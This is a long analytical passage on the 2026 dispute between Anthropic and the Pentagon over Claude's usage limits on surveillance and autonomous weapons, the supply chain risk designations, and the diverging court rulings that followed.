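Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. In early December, Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Anthropic's models could help stop. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Michael's claim that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for an exception probably comes from the same conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the two sides later gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear attack. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done.

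In a long email on 15 January, Amodei presented his proposals as technical advice. He said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise. This was a reasonable way to defend the weapons limit, but it suited the surveillance limit less well, because Anthropic would still have objected to mass surveillance by a model that made no mistakes.

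Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the Pentagon did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei had apparently tried to make that distinction, perhaps to allow systems that shoot down missiles.

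The pressure became public in mid-February, after the argument over Claude's use in the Venezuela raid. A senior administration official told Axios that the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with Anthropic. The department was asking four leading AI developers, including Anthropic, to accept use for "all lawful purposes". A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might designate the company a supply chain risk. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, confirmed that the relationship was under review. He said suppliers had to be "willing to help our warfighters win in any fight", according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

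### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:00 in the court's account) to agree to "all lawful uses". He threatened three measures if it refused, which differed greatly in their legal basis and likely damage.

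The mildest form of pressure was to stop buying from Anthropic. Any customer can do this when a contract allows it, and Amodei accepted that choosing suppliers was the Pentagon's "prerogative".

Hegseth's second threat was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He had in mind Section 3252, a defence procurement law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage them. He also said he would stop other agencies and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic, but Section 3252 does not give him the power to stop either group.

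The third threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Hegseth wanted to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. Axios described the aim as forcing the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs". Hegseth never invoked the Act, so nobody found out whether it could make a developer retrain a model or drop a term of sale.

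Amodei said the last two threats contradicted each other, because one would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other would treat Claude as essential to it. The threats make more sense as ways to pressure Anthropic into agreeing. A product can be both dangerous and essential, and a military that depends on a supplier it distrusts has a real problem, but a Pentagon that expected Anthropic to sabotage its systems would hardly have wanted to force the company to supply more software for them.

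An official quoted by Axios said the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now". This need gave the company some bargaining power but also made officials angrier about having to bargain.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. As far as he knew, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. He promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier. Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, criticised the Pentagon's threats the next day, and lawmakers from both parties raised concerns, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

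### What the last drafts said about surveillance

On the final day, the two sides disagreed mainly about data on Americans. The Atlantic reported, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that the Pentagon had repeatedly qualified its promises in earlier drafts with phrases such as "as appropriate". Those phrases would have let the Pentagon reinterpret the promises later. On the morning of 27 February, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to remove them.

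By the afternoon, however, it was clear that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on American citizens. The New York Times reported that Michael had pushed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including location and browsing data. The day before, Amodei had complained to Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and that US law permits domestic surveillance.

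If these accounts are right, the talks broke down over the activity that existing law restricts least. The accounts also weaken the Pentagon's claim that the surveillance limit was redundant, because a department with no interest in profiling Americans from purchased data would have lost little by giving up the right to do so.

There may be a more innocent explanation. Intelligence analysts might, for example, want to use commercial data to trace a foreign spy's contacts, and a broad ban on bulk analysis could hinder them. The two sides might have solved this by allowing searches that start from a named foreign suspect and prohibiting searches that profile everyone in the database. It is unclear whether either side proposed this.

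### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, although Amodei had offered to help the day before.

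A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation and that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. It would also have applied to Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. PPC Land notes that neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority in his post. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no power to impose such a ban, according to Capital Brief.

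Many civilian agencies obeyed the president within days.

| Agency | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | 27 February | Removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule and ended the government-wide deal |
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | Blocked access to Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to authorise Claude |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced an end to all use of Anthropic products |
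| State Department | By 2 March | Switched its chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until further guidance |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Early March | Issued stop-work orders to Anthropic |

The Pentagon's complaint was about military operations, so it is hard to explain why this list includes agencies like the Department of Veterans Affairs, where using Claude could not have endangered soldiers.

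The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Hegseth signed it on 3 March, Anthropic received the letter the next day, and the Pentagon announced it on 5 March. Fortune (2026) called it unprecedented. In his public reply, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected.

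That same day, the department's chief information officer issued a broader order giving officials 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks. He also told them to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. Judge Lin ruled in August that the Section 3252 designation was illegal, but a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

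The talks continued for a few days after the orders. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed they had been "within inches of a deal", according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). It is unclear whether the new wording settled the question of bulk data. According to Scientific American, Michael later posted on X that the talks were dead.

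### How much was personal or political

Anthropic had irritated the Trump administration well before the Pentagon talks. It had opposed a proposed law to stop states from regulating AI, and in autumn 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "fearmongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" as the February deadline approached. In his post, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal".

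Amodei was also hostile in an internal memo that leaked in early March. He wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He thought the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits.

Each side also accused the other of negotiating through the press, and both accusations had some basis. Amodei published an essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and gave the New York Times an interview about them in February. Officials gave anonymous quotes to reporters, and Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that senior defence officials had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight".

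Michael may also have had a financial motive. He held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to financial disclosures reported by The Guardian and ProPublica. This conflict of interest does not prove that the stock influenced him, and the Pentagon wanted the same clause from xAI.

Hostility probably did not cause the disagreement. Michael had objected to the contract terms by about September 2025, months before the worst insults, and the Pentagon also demanded "any lawful use" terms from Anthropic's competitors. A friendlier Pentagon might still have insisted on those terms and bought from another company when Anthropic refused.

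But that would not have required banning Claude at the Treasury, or banning companies that sell to the military from doing business with Anthropic. Hostility better explains these measures. Michael's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe them, partly because nobody in the government's record had called Anthropic untrustworthy or a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

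### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value, so most of the lost revenue would come from Anthropic's other customers.

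Anthropic estimated that it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. The range is so wide that the company was evidently guessing, and because it was suing over its losses, it had good reason to choose a high number.

However, three of Anthropic's deals fell through soon after the announcements, and other potential partners delayed talks. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

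The worst harm to Anthropic never happened, partly because on 26 March Lin suspended the measures at issue in her court. The government's lawyers later cited reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had done no real harm to its reputation. Lin answered that growth after her order was weak evidence of what the measures would have done without the order. By June, Bloomberg was describing Anthropic as a $965 billion company.

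Lin's answer is right about the broad ban on commerce, which lasted only about a month. But the second designation, under the other supply chain law, stayed in force while Anthropic grew. Anthropic could evidently survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a smaller developer that depended on defence work might have had to give in.

### What it cost the Pentagon

The Pentagon had to replace Claude, which was part of the Maven targeting system during the Iran campaign, but officials kept using it there after the ban. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department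 was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

The Pentagon says it had stopped using Anthropic's products by September. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on a BBC report of 5 October, says the removal was originally due by the end of August but ran about two months late because so many systems contained Claude. Two months must be an exaggeration, since the BBC report appeared only five weeks after the target date.

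Hegseth's January memo had called for systems whose components the Pentagon could replace "at commercial velocity", but replacing Claude took about seven months. The memo also made delivery of suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release a main buying criterion, and the department could no longer get that from one of the leading developers.

It is harder to determine how much military capability the Pentagon lost. Axios reported that some federal officials privately believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. These officials wanted Anthropic back, so they may have overstated its importance. But Palantir's technology chief reported no effect on operations.

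Trade associations told the California court that contractors among their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products for the government, without clear guidance on how to handle work that already contained Claude's output. Some of these companies had presumably chosen Claude because the Pentagon was using it.

### Agencies that returned to Anthropic

Lin (2026) restored the situation that existed before Trump's post, so civilian agencies could use Claude again, but she did not require the Pentagon to use it.

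Within weeks, parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had started using Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to do so.

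The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was removing Claude from its own systems at the time. Lin thought the department would not cooperate with Anthropic in this way if it really feared that the company would sabotage its models. The NSA's networks are among the most sensitive in the government, and an agency that feared sabotage would be unlikely to start there. The government could reply that a tool for finding software flaws is less dangerous than one that helps choose targets, because engineers can check each flaw before acting on it.

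It is unclear whether these agencies accepted the two retained limits. Anthropic gave national security customers some of its cybersecurity help for free, and its terms for Mythos may differ from those the Pentagon rejected. The question matters less for defensive cybersecurity, since an agency looking for flaws in its own software does not need to profile Americans or fire a weapon.

In June a White House memorandum on national security AI gave agencies another way to put pressure on suppliers. It directs the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end certain contracts as far as the law permits. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order applies to companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, such as its rule against suppliers blocking military AI systems. Agencies may end a contract for default, if the supplier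 has failed to do what it promised, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order covers intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, so a developer that repeatedly defends its limits against one could lose its work with both.

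## Two designations and two court outcomes

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress worded the laws differently and sent challenges to different courts. A judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September on largely the same facts.

### Why Anthropic sued twice

One of the laws is Section 3252, the defence procurement law that Hegseth had threatened to use in February. Anthropic could challenge the designation under that law in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose the Northern District of California. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA designation, but Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that an appeals court generally cannot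 be the first to hear other kinds of claim. Anthropic therefore could not take its whole complaint to the D.C. Circuit, and it filed a case in each court on 9 March.

The two courts therefore reviewed different actions. Judge Rita Lin, in California, considered President Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's post banning business with Anthropic, and the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA designation. In both cases, the Pentagon's reasons came mostly from the same four-page memo by Emil Michael.

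### What each law covers

Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A Senate committee wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code. In instructions from 2012, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

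FASCSA defines supply chain risk in similar but broader terms. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* column calls the law "rarely used".

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
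| With what effect | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
| Who reviews a designation | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Both laws require an official to consider whether less intrusive measures would be enough. FASCSA also normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, although an agency can postpone this step for an urgent national security reason. Section 3252 relies on internal consultation and a report to Congress instead.

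### The March injunction

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking all three measures before her while the case continued. Swift (2026) reported in *Anthropic battle against Defense Department designation moves to DC Circuit* that Lin used "strikingly blunt language" and evoked George Orwell.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on 2 April. It did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

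### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the case without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

#### Free speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government did not contest that its actions would deter an ordinary person. It argued that the case was a disagreement over contract terms and involved no speech.

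Lin rejected that argument because people can discuss matters of great public importance while negotiating a contract. She found direct evidence of the government's motive in Hegseth's post, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in Michael's memo, which said the company could not be trusted partly because it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW".

The government then had to prove that it *would* have taken the same measures if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it *could* have. It pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, because she thought officials who were close to a deal in private but punished the company in public were reacting to the publicity rather than to the company's position on the contract.

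Courts apply a more lenient First Amendment test when the government responds to speech as an employer or a buyer. Lin held that this test did not apply, because the measures went far beyond the government's own contracts, and that the government would have failed it anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer.

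#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away certain interests. Lin found that Anthropic had such an interest because the designation damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. Without a real emergency, the government should have warned the company and heard its response first. Instead, Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

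Lin thought that a hearing could have changed the result. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the company could easily have explained that it had no access to deployed models. She relied partly on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The court held that the Pentagon violated due process by putting a company on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

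#### The definition and the procedure

Lin read Section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms, because otherwise the secretary could exclude anyone he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

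The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any, and his letters to Congress left out the legally required discussion of them. Pentagon regulations require the undersecretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that the decision was arbitrary and that the security reasons were a pretext.

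Lin ruled for the government on a few points. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give the order. She also ruled for agencies that had done nothing to carry out the order, such as the Social Security Administration.

Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a potential saboteur, as a Section 3252 designation requires.

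### What Lin left the Pentagon free to do

Lin's final ruling, like her injunction, did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The department may end its contracts with Anthropic as long as it does so lawfully. It can also use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from national security systems. The ruling does not stop it from demanding an "any lawful use" clause from every supplier.

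The government argued that these ordinary powers were not enough, because Anthropic could still supply the Pentagon as a subcontractor. Lin replied that this concern did not appear in the memo and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. One rule restricts larger subcontracts with companies the government has formally barred from contracting.

Even a complete victory in her court would therefore have protected Anthropic only from punishment for defending the two retained limits. The Pentagon could still have refused to do business on those terms.

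### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to intervene in April

Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while that case was pending. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reports that they accepted the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

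Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, overstated the outcome when he called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", a remark reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* defended the judges' caution but pointed out that suspending the designation would not have forced the government to use Claude. The judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to the law firm Jones Walker. They expedited it and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. "Before" became important later because Anthropic's best evidence concerned what it could do after delivery.

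At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 3 June, Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision as a precaution (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026), and the court combined the two cases.

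### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

The panel ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

The majority's argument depends on the meanings of two verbs. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic controls Claude's behavior by training each new version, and it does not want the Pentagon to use Claude for two purposes. The majority concluded that the company might therefore "manipulate" Claude to "deny" the Pentagon some of its functions.

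According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on the company's actions, not its motives. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor in search of a narrower solution.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition. So the courts do not contradict each other, at least on what the two laws mean.

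The majority's reasoning has a gap, because the two retained limits were only contract terms. To connect them to Claude's behaviour, the majority had to suppose that Anthropic might build its objections into a future version. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do so secretly. But FASCSA covers the *risk* that someone may manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic planned to.

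#### Henderson's dissent

Courts often assume that a general term at the end of a list covers the same kind of thing as the specific terms before it. In FASCSA, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson took it to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

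She also relied on the law's history, which she thought showed Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests it knew how to require malice when it wanted to. A company can "extract data" without intending harm. Congress also wrote "any person" in FASCSA, although it had used "adversary" in the earlier law.

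Henderson's reading still seems better. If "manipulate" means "control", it covers almost anything a supplier does to its own product, and Congress would have had little need to mention sabotage. The phrase "any person" defines who can pose a risk, but not what they must do to pose one.

### Whether late notice was harmless

Anthropic learned of the exclusion only after Hegseth had signed it, and the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, after the company had sued. The Pentagon justified skipping advance notice by claiming an urgent national security interest, in what Anthropic calls "a single conclusory sentence".

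The majority held that any mistake was harmless. Anthropic had since seen the documents, responded to them and failed to persuade Hegseth, so it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from the company afterwards.

This would let an agency make up for a missing hearing by holding one later and ruling against the supplier. An agency already defending its decision in court is likely to rule that way, and Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final". Lin was stricter about the mistakes in her case, holding that an error is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

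The claim of urgency is also doubtful, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could answer that it needed time to replace Claude in its own systems but had to immediately stop contractors from building it into new ones. That reasonably explains the phase-out, but not why the department could not have given Anthropic a week to respond.

The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*. Anthropic complains that it received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", because the D.C. Circuit has required the government to give them advance notice too, unless it shows a particular need not to.

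### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for speaking?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagree about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its advocacy.

The two courts disagree partly about which speech matters. In the passage Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority contrasts the refused term with Anthropic's support for more AI regulation. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands. That criticism is much easier to connect to the designation, because Michael's memo cited it.

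The ultimatum supports the majority's view. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the clause, not that it stop talking to reporters. If Amodei had signed, the Pentagon would very probably have dropped the threat, so the refusal was a cause of the designation.

But the Pentagon's decision may have had more than one cause. It is harder to say whether it would have gone as far against a company that refused quietly, because no other developer is known to have done so. The court outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Lin put it on the government once Anthropic had shown that speech played a substantial part in the decision, and the government had little evidence to offer.

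The government told Lin that it feared hidden changes to Claude. Such changes were possible whether or not Anthropic signed the clause, so the refusal to sign does not fully explain the designation.

The two findings are compatible for the broadest measures. The Pentagon could have excluded Anthropic from its own systems because of the contract, while Hegseth banned other companies from dealing with Anthropic because he was angry. The findings are much harder to reconcile for the two designations, which Hegseth made on the same day and for nearly the same reasons. If Anthropic's statements to the press influenced one designation, they presumably influenced the other.

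### Would the rule reach any supplier with a use restriction?

Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought the majority's definition made any supplier a risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

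Some hypothetical suppliers show how far the definition extends.

| Supplier | Could it "manipulate" its product to "deny" a use? |
|---|---|
| A truck maker whose contract forbids using its trucks for riot control | Probably not, because the trucks will work anyway |
| A mapping company whose software stops working when the licence expires | Yes, because it controls the software and can decline to allow its use |
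| An AI developer that bans fully autonomous weapons | Yes, this is Anthropic's position |
| An AI developer that accepts "any lawful use" but whose training makes its model refuse some lawful requests | Probably, because its training withholds a function |

The definition therefore does not cover every use restriction. The supplier must also have some control over how the product works, and the truck maker gives that up on delivery. For software, the definition also covers suppliers that impose no restrictions. An AI developer shapes its model's behaviour whatever contract it has signed, so even one that accepts all of the Pentagon's terms could pose a supply chain risk in this sense.

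A practical argument for ignoring motive is that if a model refuses a request during an attack, the soldiers using it are in the same danger whether the developer is a foreign agent or a conscientious American company. But a definition that covers nearly all software suppliers does little to limit the government's power, so any effective limits have to come from elsewhere.

FASCSA has some other limits. The secretary must conclude that the risk justifies an exclusion and that less intrusive measures would not be enough. The supplier is entitled to notice and a chance to respond, at least eventually, and it can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. The government cannot lawfully use an exclusion to punish speech. In Anthropic's case, however, the majority accepted a complete break with the company without a study of the alternatives, excused the late notice and treated the refusal to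 sign as something other than speech. It also said that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

A later panel could apply these limits more strictly if the evidence were weaker. If the Pentagon designated a company that had accepted its terms and only criticised a war, the company would have a strong First Amendment case even under the majority's approach, because the Pentagon could not point to a refused term. A company that openly keeps a use restriction has much less protection and has to rely largely on the secretary's restraint and the Pentagon's need for its product.

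FASCSA also lets the heads of other federal agencies exclude suppliers from their own purchases. Anthropic was probably referring to this when it objected that the majority gives "virtually unchecked power" to the secretary "(and others)". The wording is exaggerated, since courts can still review an exclusion, but the majority left them little to check.

### Which measures are in force

In late November 2026, only one of the measures that Anthropic challenged still applied.

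| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out and held that a permanent injunction was justified |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government concedes that no statute authorised it |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin ruled it unlawful and decided to cancel it |
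| FASCSA designation | In force |

Anthropic therefore cannot supply Claude for the Pentagon's systems, either directly or through a contractor. Civilian agencies may use Claude or decline to buy it. A company that sells to the Pentagon may still use Claude in the rest of its business. It is unclear how the NSA's reported use of Mythos fits with the exclusion.

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may insist on an "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth's policy of putting the clause into all AI contracts is still in place.

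### Appeals and the petition for rehearing

The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal may no longer matter much, because the injunction was temporary and Lin issued a final ruling in August. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against that ruling too. The government normally has 60 days to appeal in a civil case, so the deadline would have been in late October if counted from the day of the ruling. However, Lin dealt with the precise relief in a separate order, so the deadline may have been later.

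On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic challenges the majority on the definition, the late notice, due process and retaliation, and points to the conflict with Lin's ruling. Groups such as former national security officials, civil liberties organisations and 149 former judges had filed fifteen outside briefs.

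Rehearing by the full court requires a majority of the judges eligible to vote. Eleven judges took part when the court agreed to rehear an unrelated case in June, according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re: Donald J. Trump* (2026). If the same 11 vote on Anthropic's petition, six must support it. Henderson will probably vote for rehearing, and Katsas and Rao will probably vote against it.

*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published in Lawfare on 20 November, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. These cases are only modest evidence, because they do not show how many similar petitions the court turned down. The split between the judges and the apparent conflict with *Hesai* are better reasons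 to expect a rehearing.

The petition was still pending when Morse wrote. Even if the court grants it, the exclusion will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges also suspend it, which the panel refused to do in April. If Anthropic wins only on the argument that notice came late, it may get only a new decision from Hegseth. In *Hesai*, the court found a procedural violation but left the company on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

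## What OpenAI, Google, xAI and others agreed to

To replace Anthropic, the Pentagon needed other developers to sell it comparable models on terms it preferred. On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted "all lawful use" of its model Grok. Until then, Claude had been the only model available in the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI reached a deal the day the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Google followed in April, and the Pentagon announced several more agreements in May.

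These companies could have asked for limits of their own. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that procurement law lets a supplier restrict how the government uses its product if both sides agree. But every developer that signed after 27 February already knew what had happened to the developer that refused.

OpenAI's terms are easier to find than its rivals' because OpenAI has published several clauses. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of the papers, and only OpenAI's covered use on classified networks. For the other companies, the public has to rely on press reports and short official statements.

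### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal late that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He had publicly backed Anthropic hours before, as Fortune (2026) noted, and later called the deal "definitely rushed".

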